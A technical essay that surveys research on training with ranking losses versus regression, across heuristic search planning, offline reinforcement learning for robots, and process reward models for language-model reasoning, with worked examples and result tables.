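An ideal search would expand only states on the optimal path that it returns. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, prove that this happens exactly when some optimal path's state in the open list always scores strictly lower than every other open state. They call such a heuristic a perfect ranking. The proof is short. If the path's state always comes first, the search never leaves the path, and if the search never leaves the path, that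 state must have come first every time. (With a tie, the search could also stay on the path by luck, which the strict inequality ignores.)

In a small example, the optimal path runs from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to the goal s₃. Expanding s₀ also produces s₄ and s₅, and expanding s₁ also produces s₆ and s₇.

| State that must score lowest | Other states in the open list |
|---|---|
| s₁ | s₄, s₅ |
| s₂ | s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ |
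| s₃ (goal) | s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ |

This makes ten comparisons. Chrestien and colleagues write out the first six, and the other four follow from their definition, because the search has to select the goal before it can stop. No comparison involves two states on the path, since only one of them is open at a time. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ score 5, 7 and 6 and all the others score 9, greedy search goes straight to the goal, even though the score rises after the first step. If each action costs 1, the true costs of reaching the goal from s₁, s₂ and s₃ are 2, 1 and 0. A heuristic that gets all three right but scores s₄ at 1.5 sends greedy search to s₄ first.

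### Where the true cost falls short

Greedy search can return a suboptimal plan even when it uses the exact cost-to-goal. In another example from the same paper, a route from A to the goal through B costs 8 + 3 = 11, and a route through C and D costs 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. The remaining cost is 3 from B and 8 from C, so greedy search picks B and returns the route that costs 11. A* adds the cost so far to the remaining cost, so it compares 11 with 10 and takes the route through C and D.

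Greedy search found a worse plan here, but it expanded no unnecessary states. If all actions have positive costs, the best successor of a state has a lower true cost than the state itself, and therefore than everything else in the open list. So with exact values, greedy search never has to backtrack. If all actions also cost the same, the plan it finds is optimal.

Even with exact values, A* can expand unnecessary states when many states tie. Suppose an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only left or down. Every route takes 8 moves, so g + h, the moves made plus the moves remaining, is 8 in every square. If A* breaks ties in favour of the oldest state, it expands all 24 other squares before selecting the goal. If it breaks ties in favour of the lowest h, it expands only 8.

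No tie-breaking rule is reliably best when the heuristic is inexact. *Expansion Counts under Standard A* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (2026) proves that for any two standard rules, each expands more states than the other on some problems, with no limit on the difference.

The true cost is therefore a good target in many problems, especially when all actions cost the same. The case for ranking depends mostly on how the search performs when the learned heuristic is imperfect.

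### A loss for each kind of search

Counting the violated comparisons gives a 0-1 loss, which Chrestien and colleagues replace with the logistic loss. For a state p on the path and another open state q, the two versions are

A*: log(1 + exp[g(p) + h(p) − g(q) − h(q)])

greedy search: log(1 + exp[h(p) − h(q)]),

summed over all the comparisons in each training problem. The A* version is a margin-adjusted logistic loss, with g(p) − g(q) as the margin. In the example with two routes, C is 6 cheaper to reach than B, so A* needs only that C's heuristic value is less than 6 above B's. The exact values of 8 and 3 meet this condition and give a loss of 0.31. The greedy loss for the same pair is 5.01, and training on it would push C below B.

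If all actions cost the same, the state on the path is at least as many steps from the start as any other open state, so the margin is never negative. A perfect ranking for A* is then also perfect for greedy search, but the reverse is not always true.

Chrestien and colleagues also argue that ranking is easier to learn than cost, because applying a strictly increasing function to one solution of the ranking problem gives another solution. This is true for greedy search. For A*, multiplying the heuristic h by ten can reverse the order of two states, so the ranking problem has fewer solutions than they suggest.

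### Tests in eight domains

The experiments trained neural networks on problems that existing planners had solved. Five of the domains were standard planning tasks, including Elevators and Spanner, in which a worker collects tools along a one-way route. The others were sliding puzzles, mazes with teleports, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Regression used squared error on states along the solution path. The full ranking loss also used states one action off the path. A third loss ranked only states on the path, training the network to score each state lower than the one before it.

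The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over three runs. "Full ranking" means the loss designed for the search in question.

| Domain | A*: regression | A*: path-only ranking | A*: full ranking | Greedy: regression | Greedy: path-only ranking | Greedy: full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Elevators | 36 | 75 | 91 | 76 | 79 | 85 |
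| Sokoban, 6 boxes | 51 | 59 | 76 | 51 | 56 | 71 |
| Maze, 60 × 60 | 32 | 35 | 49 | 34 | 36 | 48 |
| Sliding puzzle, 7 × 7 | 32 | 36 | 39 | 32 | 35 | 36 |

With A*, full ranking beat regression in all eight domains, and in Elevators it cut the average number of expanded states from 657 to 33. With greedy search, the two methods tied in four of the five standard planning domains, so the paper's statement that ranking is always better is too strong. The greedy result for Elevators is uncertain because the ranking scores had a standard deviation of 11 points. The advantage was more consistent in Sokoban, the mazes and the sliding puzzles, where the hardest test problems were larger than any in training.

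Matching the loss to the search algorithm also mattered. A* solved 49% of the largest mazes with a heuristic trained on the loss for A*, compared with 37% with one trained on the loss for greedy search.

*On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) reported different results after training heuristics with the greedy ranking loss on small problems and testing them on much larger ones. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, these heuristics solved 24% of problems, against 70% for those trained by regression. In Visitall, where a robot has to visit squares of a grid, they solved none, against 99%. They did better than regression only in Ferry, where they solved 61% against 1%, and they ran out of memory in the fourth domain. However, the regression models learned corrections to an existing heuristic that could solve 86% of the Visitall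 problems by itself, which gave them a large advantage there.

### How much of the gain comes from ranking?

Path-only ranking uses the same states as regression, so extra states can't explain its lead over regression. With A*, path-only ranking accounts for 39 of the 55 points gained in Elevators, but only 8 of 25 in Sokoban with six boxes and 3 of 17 in the largest mazes. The rest of the gain appeared only when training included states off the path.

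A fair comparison would also train regression on those states, but this requires solving a new problem from each state to compute its true cost. The ranking loss needs only the fact that a state is not on the recorded path. Much of its advantage may therefore come from easily obtained labels for states that regression is not trained on.

These labels can be wrong. On the 5 × 5 grid, moving left and moving down are equally good in most squares, but a recorded path that goes left labels the square below as worse. If another path in the training set goes down, the labels conflict and the loss can't reach zero. Regression has no such conflict, because both squares have the same true cost. Chrestien and colleagues trained on one path, on two paths and on all 70, and A* still went straight to the goal each time. But that example stored a separate number for each square, and such conflicts may cause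 more trouble in a network that has to generalise across many problems.

Their argument that ranking learns faster is weaker. It uses bounds in which the error shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Since n states form roughly n² pairs, the error would shrink about as 1/n for ranking and 1/√n for regression, ignoring logarithms. The bounds assume independent examples, and the researchers acknowledge that pairs from the same problem are not independent. For example, a path of 20 steps with three off-path successors at each step gives 630 comparisons, but only 80 scores determine all of them.

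Most of those comparisons are also redundant for greedy search. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) points out that a ranking is transitive, so the number of comparisons needed grows only linearly with path length. If each state on the path scores lower than its predecessor and no higher than its siblings, it also scores lower than every older state in the open list. The 20-step path then needs 80 comparisons instead of 630.

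### A ranking that allows ties

Chen and Thiébaux (2024), in *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning*, use this shorter list for problems whose states include quantities, such as the remaining capacity of a vehicle. If an action of cost w leads from a parent state p to the next state c on the path, and q is a sibling of c, they require

h(p) − h(c) ≥ w and h(q) − h(c) ≥ 0.

A sibling may tie with the state on the path, so the method does not have to rank an equally good state lower. The first condition also sets a minimum scale for the scores. For a heuristic that is a weighted sum of features, a linear program finds the weights that minimise the total violation of these conditions plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a neural network, the conditions become hinge losses.

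With weighted sums, ranking solved 445 of 720 test problems and regression solved 379. The difference came from Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, where ranking solved all 90 problems and regression solved 22. In the other seven domains combined, regression solved 357 problems and ranking solved 355. With neural networks, ranking led by only 326 to 319. Regression again trained only on states along the path.

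*Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) followed this with about a million planning runs. The best ranking model solved 447 of 900 problems, and the best regression model solved 431. In their best configurations, the three ranking methods solved between 401 and 447, so the choice of ranking method mattered more than the choice between ranking and regression. These ranking models were also trained on the extra sibling states.

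Chen also found no strong correlation between training scores and the number of problems solved, for either ranking or regression. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), however, had found in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* that Kendall's tau was a better indicator of a heuristic's quality for greedy search than root-mean-square error.

### Recent work on actions

Search programs can score actions instead of states. *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning* (2025) trained heuristics for sets of actions and found that regression performed poorly compared with ranking. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) found one reason regression can fail. They trained networks to predict action values from optimal plans, which contain only the actions the planner took. The networks predicted the costs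 of those actions well but often gave the other actions the same values.

Their remedy adds a penalty for each action a that the planner did not take:

max(0, h\*(s) + 1 − Q(s,a)),

where h\*(s) is the true cost from state s and Q(s,a) is the predicted cost of starting with a. If the true cost is 6 and the network predicts 6 for an untaken action, the penalty is 1, and it disappears once the prediction reaches 7. The values of the planner's actions stay in units of cost, while the other actions only have to score worse.

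With one network design, this let the policy handle Blocksworld problems with up to 54 blocks, up from 5. The policy solved an average of 58% of problems from a 2023 planning competition, compared with 27% for a policy based on regressed state values and 55% for LAMA, a standard planner. As in the earlier comparisons, the training that produced the gain also added information about options that the original training data left out.

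Regression can learn about wrong turns and dead ends from the program's own searches. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) used data from such searches to train a program with squared-error Q-learning and no ranking loss. After training on Blocksworld problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the program solved every test problem, with up to 488 blocks, by simply taking the action with the highest value. This supports the view that missing data caused much of the trouble with regression, although the study did not test a ranking loss on the same data.

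The same values were less reliable for ordering the open list. In Spanner, taking the best action in each state solved every problem, but using the values in weighted A*, which gives h more weight than g, solved only 27%. In Blocksworld, the figures were 100% and 79%. In Sokoban, however, search raised the success rate from 14% to 32%. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the drops partly to the huge number of available actions and partly to scores that are not comparable across states. Because the open list mixes states from different parts of the problem, a loss that compares only actions in the same state would not directly fix the comparability problem.

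In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) argue that ranking actions within a state helps when one policy has to work in many domains, because distances to the goal aren't on the same scale across domains. They trained a policy to pick the planner's action in seven domains and tested it on an eighth, holding out each of the eight in turn. On average, it solved 22.6% of large problems, compared with 3.3% for random choice. All the versions they compared rank actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether regression would have done worse.

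Many programs still learn numerical values. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) describes training heuristics by minimizing squared error against bootstrapped targets. In *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance* (2025), reinforcement learning produces a value function that the planner uses only to order states.

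### Comparison training in games

Game programs learned from comparisons long before these planners did. Tesauro introduced comparison training for backgammon in 1989. His network received two positions that a player could move to and learned which one an expert preferred. It was smaller and played better than his earlier networks, which had learned a numerical score for each move. Tesauro used this method in Neurogammon, which won the backgammon event at the first Computer Olympiad that year. His later program, TD-Gammon, surpassed Neurogammon through self-play, even though TD training can temporarily make play worse.

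In 1991, Utgoff and Clouse combined TD learning with an expert's preferences. They assumed that each state the expert chose should score higher than its siblings. If the score is a weighted sum of features, each preference is a linear inequality in the weights, like the conditions in Chen and Thiébaux's linear program.

Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza won the 2006 world computer championship in shogi (Japanese chess). Hoki tuned its evaluation function on expert games so that, after a short search, the expert's move would score higher than the alternatives. Self-play later replaced this approach. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Elmo, a leading shogi program, without using any human games. AlphaZero's value output was trained with squared error to predict the result of the game, and a separate output was trained to predict how often the search chose each move.

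These successors changed both the loss and the source of the data, so their success doesn't show that regression is better than comparison on the same data. Expert games are limited in number and quality, while a program can play as many games against itself as its computing resources allow.

AlphaZero's method also did not transfer easily to planning. Aichmüller and colleagues trained a version with their own program's network design, and it solved no test problems in six of ten domains. They note that a larger search budget or a more efficient implementation might improve the result.

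## Does ranking actions help offline reinforcement learning and robot control?

A planning program can use the rules to work out where an untried action leads, but an offline reinforcement learning agent has only a fixed dataset, with no record of what untried actions would do. The critic scores those actions anyway, and Q-learning uses the highest score in the next state to compute its targets. Suppose the thermostat's records for 65°F contain high and off but never low, and the network estimates the value of low as 9.5 when it is really 7. The target for a step into 65°F is then 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 instead of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. An agent that could act would try low and correct its estimate. An offline agent can't do this, so the error remains and bootstrapping carries it to earlier states.

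The error can also grow with each update. Gulcehre and colleagues built a small problem in which two successive states have scores w and βw, where w is a single network weight. The dataset contains the step from the first state to the second, which earns no reward, but no step out of the second. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1.2, the target for the first state is 1.08w, so w grows by 8% each time the network fits its target. This growth has no limit, although both states are worth 0. The dataset includes every step of the best route, so good demonstrations alone don't prevent the failure.

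### The comparison inside conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), lowers the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and raises the scores of actions in the dataset. It adds this term to the TD loss:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the dataset's actions),

where α sets the strength. This is a crude pairwise loss in which the dataset action always wins. Unlike the slope of a hinge or logistic loss, the slope of this term never changes, however far the dataset action leads. The 2020 paper proves that CQL is "gap-expanding", meaning that it separates dataset actions from overrated unseen ones by more than their true values do.

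How far a score moves depends on how common the action is. Suppose action a makes up a share μ(a) of the data in some state, the policy picks it with probability π(a), and its TD target y stays fixed. If the TD loss is half the squared error, the total loss is lowest at

Q(a) = y − α[π(a)/μ(a) − 1].

If the data never contain the action but the policy sometimes picks it, its score has no floor.

Now suppose a badly tuned thermostat produced the data at 65°F, choosing low 90% of the time and high 10%, and the targets are correct, at 7 for low and 8 for high. With α = 1, if the policy always chooses high, the better setting, the score for high falls to −1 and the score for low rises to 8. A policy that keeps shifting towards the higher score ends up choosing high only 19% of the time, where both settings score 7.1, so it hardly improves on the original thermostat.

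*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports such a drop on two simulated robots. CQL performed worse as the researchers mixed more random behaviour into expert data, although those mixtures also contained less expert behaviour to learn from. A later variant, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), stops lowering an action's score once it falls to the value of a reference policy, but every dataset action still ranks on top, including those from failed attempts.

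### Ranking recorded actions above the rest

In 2021, Gulcehre and colleagues combined two remedies in a method called Regularized Behavior Value Estimation. The first computes the TD target from the action that the recorded agent took next, instead of the action with the highest score. The critic then learns the value of the policy that produced the data, and no unseen action enters the targets. The agent chooses greedily only after training. This single round of policy improvement can bring the agent close to optimal performance. In one of their grid worlds, random behaviour has a value of −9.5 from the starting square, acting greedily on the values of random behaviour has a value of 42.2, and the optimal policy has a value of 42.4.

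That greedy step could still pick an unseen action whose value is overestimated. The second remedy is therefore the squared hinge loss from the section on losses, which gives extra weight to high-return episodes so that it doesn't favour the actions of a poor policy. The researchers set the margin at 0.05 on Atari, so the loss reaches zero once the recorded action's value exceeds the others by that small amount, whereas CQL's term keeps widening the gap.

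On 37 Atari games, the method had a higher median score than CQL and the other offline methods in the comparison. In an ablation on nine other games, adding the ranking term brought the largest improvement, both with the new target and with ordinary Q-learning. With the full dataset, changing the target alone made little difference.

With smaller datasets, the new target became more important than the ranking term. Q-learning overestimated values severely even with the ranking term, while the new target kept overestimation low with or without it. Ranking the recorded action first doesn't prevent errors in the targets if the targets still take a maximum over unseen actions.

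The results also depended on the quality of the data. On a task in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional video-game environments, imitating an expert's recorded actions worked better than every value-based method. When a quarter of the recorded actions were random, imitation did much worse, and Regularized Behavior Value Estimation outperformed it.

### Ranking actions that nobody took

*RankQ*, from May 2026, goes further and invents actions to rank. It's a method for offline-to-online learning, in which an agent first trains on a fixed dataset and then continues with new experience. It sorts recorded episodes into successes and failures. For each action a from a successful episode, it constructs four alternatives in the same state:

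| Alternative | Construction |
|---|---|
| Noisy | a plus Gaussian noise, usually with a standard deviation of 0.15 per coordinate |
| Very noisy | a plus twice the same noise |
| Random | a uniform draw from the whole action range, −1 to 1 |
| Permuted | an action recorded in an unrelated state |

The successful action should score above all four. The noisy action should also score above the very noisy one, and the very noisy one above the random one. In failed episodes, the only requirement is that the recorded action scores above a random one. This makes seven comparisons, each with a logistic loss, and the total is

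α₀ × (six comparisons from successes) + α₁ × (one comparison from failures) + TD loss.

The critic's ranking of poor actions matters because robot actions are continuous. The policy improves by following the critic's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action raises its score most. Giving the successful action the highest score doesn't ensure that the gradient at other actions points towards it. In a two-dimensional illustration, successful actions fill a circle and failed ones lie to its right. Following the gradient led many starting actions to recorded failures under CQL and Cal-QL, while the largest number reached the circle under RankQ.

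#### When closeness misleads

RankQ's chain of comparisons assumes that actions nearer a successful one are better on average. Suppose a robot steers its gripper past a post by choosing a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers between −0.3 and 0.3 hit the post. If the recorded successful action is 0.35, close to the edge of the blocked range, a noisy copy of it succeeds about 63% of the time and a very noisy copy 58%. A random action succeeds 70% of the time, because most of the range is clear, but RankQ ranks it last.

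If passing on the left is also quicker, the best action may be −0.6, but the ranking loss lowers its score. The TD loss can correct this only after the data include attempts on the left. According to the paper, nearby actions can have very different effects, but its policies usually concentrate on one kind of action. This limits the harm but doesn't help the robot discover the quicker route.

The success labels are also coarse because each one covers a whole episode. If the robot fumbles a grasp but recovers and succeeds, RankQ still ranks the fumble above the alternative actions. In a failed episode, the recorded action may be the one that dropped the object, and a random movement might have avoided the drop.

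### What RankQ achieved

The first tests used seven D4RL tasks, four with a simulated ant in a maze and three with a robot hand. All results are averages over three random seeds. In the two larger mazes, RankQ finished with success rates of 91.2% and 84.7%, while the best other methods reached 82.8% and 74.0%. In the smaller mazes, every method that used the dataset finished above 95%. On the hand tasks, RankQ matched the best method or came within two points of it.

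These figures were measured after further training in the simulator. After the offline stage alone, RankQ had no general advantage on these tasks. On one of the hand tasks, it succeeded 5% of the time, while Cal-QL succeeded 75% of the time. The mazes needed a higher weight on the successful comparisons (α₀ = 20 instead of 1) because successful steps made up less than 5% of a typical batch. The researchers could not reproduce some published baseline results with the released code, so their comparisons use their own runs.

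The larger gains came from fine-tuning a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For each of three simulated tasks, the dataset contained 200 of the model's own attempts, and the online stage added only 800 more.

| Task | Success before training | RankQ after offline stage | RankQ at the end | Best other method at the end |
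|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto plate | 73.5% | 89.7% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Cube stacking | 24.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% | 29.7% |
| Spoon into bowl | 20.5% | 47.8% | 80.0% | 39.3% |

The average lead over the next best method is 38.2 percentage points, and the next best method is different on each task. Here the offline stage did help by itself. About 80% of the recorded attempts at cube stacking and the spoon task were failures, so ranking every dataset action first, as CQL does, was a poor guide to which actions to take.

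RankQ's lead shrank when the researchers repeated the cube-stacking training with more data, using 800 recorded attempts and 24 times as many new attempts per update. RankQ reached an 88.0% success rate, 13.7 points above Cal-QL, and its successful attempts took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 for Cal-QL. It also trained in about 12 hours instead of 20 because it needs fewer evaluations of the critic.

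The researchers then ran the cube-stacking policies on a real robot for 288 trials, 72 per policy. Success rose from 43.1% for the original model to 88.9% for RankQ. But Cal-QL reached 84.7%, three fewer successful trials than RankQ, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in simulation rather than from ranking. The RankQ version that scored 88.9% was saved 40% of the way through online training. The fully trained version scored 84.7%, the same as Cal-QL. It had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height, which worked in the simulator but made real cubes bounce.

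#### Which comparisons mattered

In ablations on the small cube-stacking dataset, performance collapsed without the permuted actions, success fell without the noisy ones, and removing the random ones made little difference. CQL did not improve much on the starting policy, either with a logistic loss or when conditioned on successful episodes. On D4RL, the most useful comparisons varied by task. The ranking also had to continue during online training. When the researchers stopped it after the offline stage, final success fell to 33% in cube stacking and 9% in the spoon task.

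None of these versions used regression to train the values of the invented actions, for instance with targets slightly below the value of the successful action. The tests therefore show that information about invented actions helps, but not that a ranking loss is the best way to supply it. The planning experiments in the previous section did not settle this either.

### A robot critic that did not need the ranking term

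A critic that scores every recorded action perfectly can still have a misleading gradient. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose an action has two coordinates, u and v, and v is 0 in all the data. The critics u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v agree on every recorded action, but the first gives a higher score when v is raised and the second when v is lowered.

RankQ fills this gap with invented comparisons, while RetraQ, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses the robot's existing flow policy. A flow policy generates an action by gradually removing noise, so it contains information about which actions resemble the demonstrations. RetraQ uses this information to weaken the parts of the gradient that lead away from such actions, takes a step, and moves the resulting action back towards them. In a 16-dimensional test problem, repeatedly following the raw gradient produced actions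 that the critic scored at 1.50 but whose true value was −16.8. With RetraQ, the critic's score was 0.84 and the true value was 0.83.

Researchers trained a critic partly with a ranking loss for a real robot that plugs in a phone charger. They repeatedly returned the robot to roughly the same point in the task, changed its next second of movement, let the policy finish and recorded whether it succeeded. This gave 270 usable attempts from four such points. The loss combined ordinary classification of each attempt as a success or failure with a logistic ranking term, given ten times the weight, that trained the critic to score successes above failures from the same point.

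Removing the ranking loss changed almost nothing. At moments left out of training, the critic's reliability in scoring successes above failures was 0.741 with the ranking loss and 0.745 without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The critic's design may explain this. It adds a term for the situation to a term for the action, and with only four moments, the situation term can give each one its own level. Classification can therefore remove the offset between moments without using pairs, like regression with a free constant per context. The action term had only three adjustable weights, which also left little room for the two losses to produce different results. The test was small, but it compared the losses directly, using the same data and critic design.

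The critic also gave only a direction in which to change the action. Its action term was linear, so its score kept rising along one straight line and never reached a best point. A linear critic trained without ranking would have the same limit. Liu and colleagues set the length of the step separately, so multiplying all of the critic's scores by ten would not have changed it. They kept the step far smaller than the changes they had tried in the data. A more flexible critic could in principle have found a best action, but it fitted the training data better and did worse on moments it had not seen, at 0.694.

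With the linear critic guiding each critical movement, the robot's success rate rose from 55.0% to 76.7% over 60 trials. The best alternative way of using the same critic reached 63.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An hour of online training raised success to 100%, but the critic for that stage used no ranking loss. It learned from ordinary experience, in which no two attempts start from the same state, so there were no pairs to compare.

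### Ordering moments in a robot's attempt

Comparisons can also train the reward instead of the critic. A progress model estimates from video how much of a task the robot has completed, and reinforcement learning then rewards increases in that estimate. The easiest labels to obtain come from time. For example, frame 40 of a 100-frame demonstration is labeled 0.4. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) uses only the order of the frames. It keeps the first frame in place, shuffles the others and trains a model to recover their order. Both approaches assume that progress rises with time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that this holds on successful demonstrations. It fails when, for example, a robot drops a cup and loses progress.

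In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) keep the time labels for successful videos and add comparisons between whole attempts. The model learns to judge which of two videos better completes the task, so it can learn from failed attempts without needing numerical labels for them. They tested the additions one at a time, on simulated tasks and on videos from new real-world scenes. They computed Kendall's tau between the model's final scores and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

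| Training signal | Tau, simulated tasks | Tau, new real scenes | Correlation with time in successful simulated videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| With comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

Comparisons improved the order of attempts even without failed attempts, using substitutes such as a demonstration played partly backwards as the worse video. In the simulated tasks, this made the scores within successful videos slightly less accurate. Including failed attempts removed this loss of accuracy and raised tau further. On two simulated tasks, policies learned faster with rewards from the full model than with rewards from the reduced versions.

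Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, argue that comparing whole attempts misses the direction of change from one moment to the next, which a reward needs. Their reward for a step is γ times the new progress estimate minus the old one. If progress falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the robot drops the cup, the reward with γ = 0.99 is −0.30. A model that has learned only that later moments are better might instead raise its estimate to 0.65, which would give the drop a reward of +0.04.

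Their annotators mark such events without rating how severe they are. A squared hinge loss then requires the score after a drop to be lower than the scores before the drop and after the recovery. Nie and colleagues compared this with other training signals on four simulated tasks, with the same starting model and amount of practice. With time labels alone, the success rate averaged 19.6% over training. Adding comparisons of whole attempts left it at 19.4%, while adding comparisons within attempts raised it to 36.7%. A control with the same mix of data but no comparison loss reached 19.1%, so the extra data alone did not produce the gain.

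This result supports comparisons more clearly than the RankQ experiments do, because the control separates the effect of the loss from that of the data. But it doesn't support learning from order alone. A model that continued training on the comparisons without time labels satisfied the most held-out comparisons (58.9%, against 54.5% for the combined version), yet its policies did worse on all four tasks. Its rewards were close to zero because its progress estimates varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, compared with 0.51 for the combined version. Rescaling these estimates might have recovered some of the lost signal, but Nie and colleagues did not do so.

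## Does ranking reasoning steps help language models?

A language model that solves a problem in steps is also an agent making a sequence of decisions. The state is again the problem plus the text so far, but an action is now a whole solution step instead of a single token. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, without discounting, then Q(s,a) is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it writes step a and continues as usual. Adding a given step to a text always produces the same longer text, so Q(s,a) also equals the state value of that text.

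Sampling continuations after a reasoning step can estimate Q, the probability of reaching the right answer from there. If six of eight continuations reach it, the estimate is 0.75. Math-Shepherd, a common training set, keeps only a yes-or-no label and counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, a poor step whose continuations succeed 10% of the time would still be labeled correct 57% of the time.

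A process reward model is a network that scores reasoning steps. If its labels come from rollouts, it is a critic, because it predicts the final outcome. Other process reward models learn from people's judgements of whether each step is correct. Correctness is a different quantity, because a correct step may not help solve the problem and a small mistake may do no harm.

Developers use models that score reasoning steps to choose among complete answers, to guide a search through partial solutions, or to supply rewards for training. Choosing the next step for one partial solution requires only a ranking of the candidate steps. Choosing between complete solutions requires comparing steps that follow different texts, so the scores need a common baseline. A training reward usually also needs the differences between scores to be meaningful. A loss that compares only steps with the same preceding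 text provides neither a common baseline nor meaningful differences.

### Ordering the steps of one solution

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, trained a critic on the order of the steps within a single solution. They call it the Process Q-value Model (PQM). Its scores represent the log-odds of success, which have the same order as the probabilities. Their theorem gives the order as

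last wrong step < … < first wrong step ≪ Q₀ < first correct step < … < last correct step,

where Q₀ is the value of the problem before any step.

The theorem assumes an ideal policy that usually follows a correct step with another correct one and is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one. Suppose the second step is correct 90% of the time after a correct first step, and the chance of success is 0.9 after a correct second step and 0.1 after a wrong one. The chance of success after the first step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A correct second step raises it by only 0.08, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.72, which is why the theorem has a large gap between the Q-values of wrong steps and Q₀.

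The proof assumes that all correct continuations are equally promising. In practice, a valid rearrangement of an equation can fail to advance the solution and lower the chance of success, so the theorem describes correct steps only on average. Li and Li checked the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in place of the ideal policy, using 32 continuations per step. The success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and it rose on average along the correct steps.

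Their loss adapts the Plackett-Luce loss. For each correct step t, it is

−log[e^(Q_t) / (Σ_c e^(Q_c) + Σ_w e^(Q_w + ζ))],

where c runs over Q₀ and the correct steps up to and including t, w runs over all the wrong steps, and ζ is a margin. With ζ = 4, a wrong step that scores −3 counts as if it scored 1. The loss ignores the order among wrong steps, because Math-Shepherd automatically labels everything after the first error as wrong.

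Li and Li fix Q₀ at 0 for every problem, whether easy or hard, so scores from different problems cannot be compared as chances of success. Solutions to the same problem share a reference point, so their scores can still be used to choose among them.

The critic was tested on 500 competition problems, with 128 sampled solutions to each. Each solution was scored by its worst step, and the highest-scoring one was selected. The table gives the percentage of selected solutions with the right answer. "Classification" is the usual pointwise method, which trains the critic with cross-entropy to label each step correct or wrong.

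| Model that wrote the solutions | One random solution | Classification | PQM, ζ = 0 | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 42.0 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 39.8 | 46.6 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The largest gain, 11.6 points, came from a margin of 2, which did slightly worse than classification on the other two models' solutions. A margin of 4 beat classification on all three, but two of those gains were under three points, or at most 13 problems. Without a margin, ranking did much worse than classification in two of the three cases. The runs without a margin used about 11% less training data, but runs with a margin of 4 on the same reduced data scored 44.6, 37.4 and 48.2. Learning the order of steps was therefore not enough, and the critic also had to learn that wrong steps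 are far worse than correct ones. Classification teaches this by pushing the scores of wrong steps towards 0 and those of correct steps towards 1.

Ranking did not make up for a shortage of data either. When trained on half the data or less, both methods did worse than random at choosing from 128 solutions.

PQM compares successive steps of one solution, like the path-only ranking loss for planners. It does not compare alternative next steps from the same partial solution, which a search has to choose between. It still helped in beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each step. When the search kept eight partial solutions, it solved 31.6% of problems with PQM and 26.4% with a classifier for one language model, and 29.2% and 24.2% for another.

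### Turning search estimates into pairs

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, trained a critic on rival steps. They used tree search to produce solutions and value estimates for 747,000 mathematics problems. At each point in the tree, a language model writes several candidate steps, each with Python code, and the program discards any step whose code fails. The search then selects the step with the highest

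Q + c√(ln N_parent / N),

where N is the number of visits to the step, N_parent the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant. The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried.

Each rollout continues to a final answer and adds 1 to the total of every step on its route if the answer is right, or subtracts 1 if it is wrong. A step's Q is its total divided by the number of times it was visited. For example, a step with four successes and one failure has a Q of 3/5, or 0.6.

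The search normally used only 16 rollouts per problem, so many of these estimates are noisy. A step that succeeds 70% of the time has a true Q of 0.4 on this scale, but an average over five independent rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.41. Guan and colleagues argue that such estimates can reliably separate good steps from bad ones, though they can't score each step precisely.

They therefore take the two candidates with the highest Q and the two with the lowest at each step, which gives four high-low pairs for a logistic loss. The high candidates must lead to a right answer and the low ones to a wrong answer. All four follow the same text, except at the final step. With error-free labels, the network's scores would otherwise grow without limit, but its last layer restricts them to between −1 and 1.

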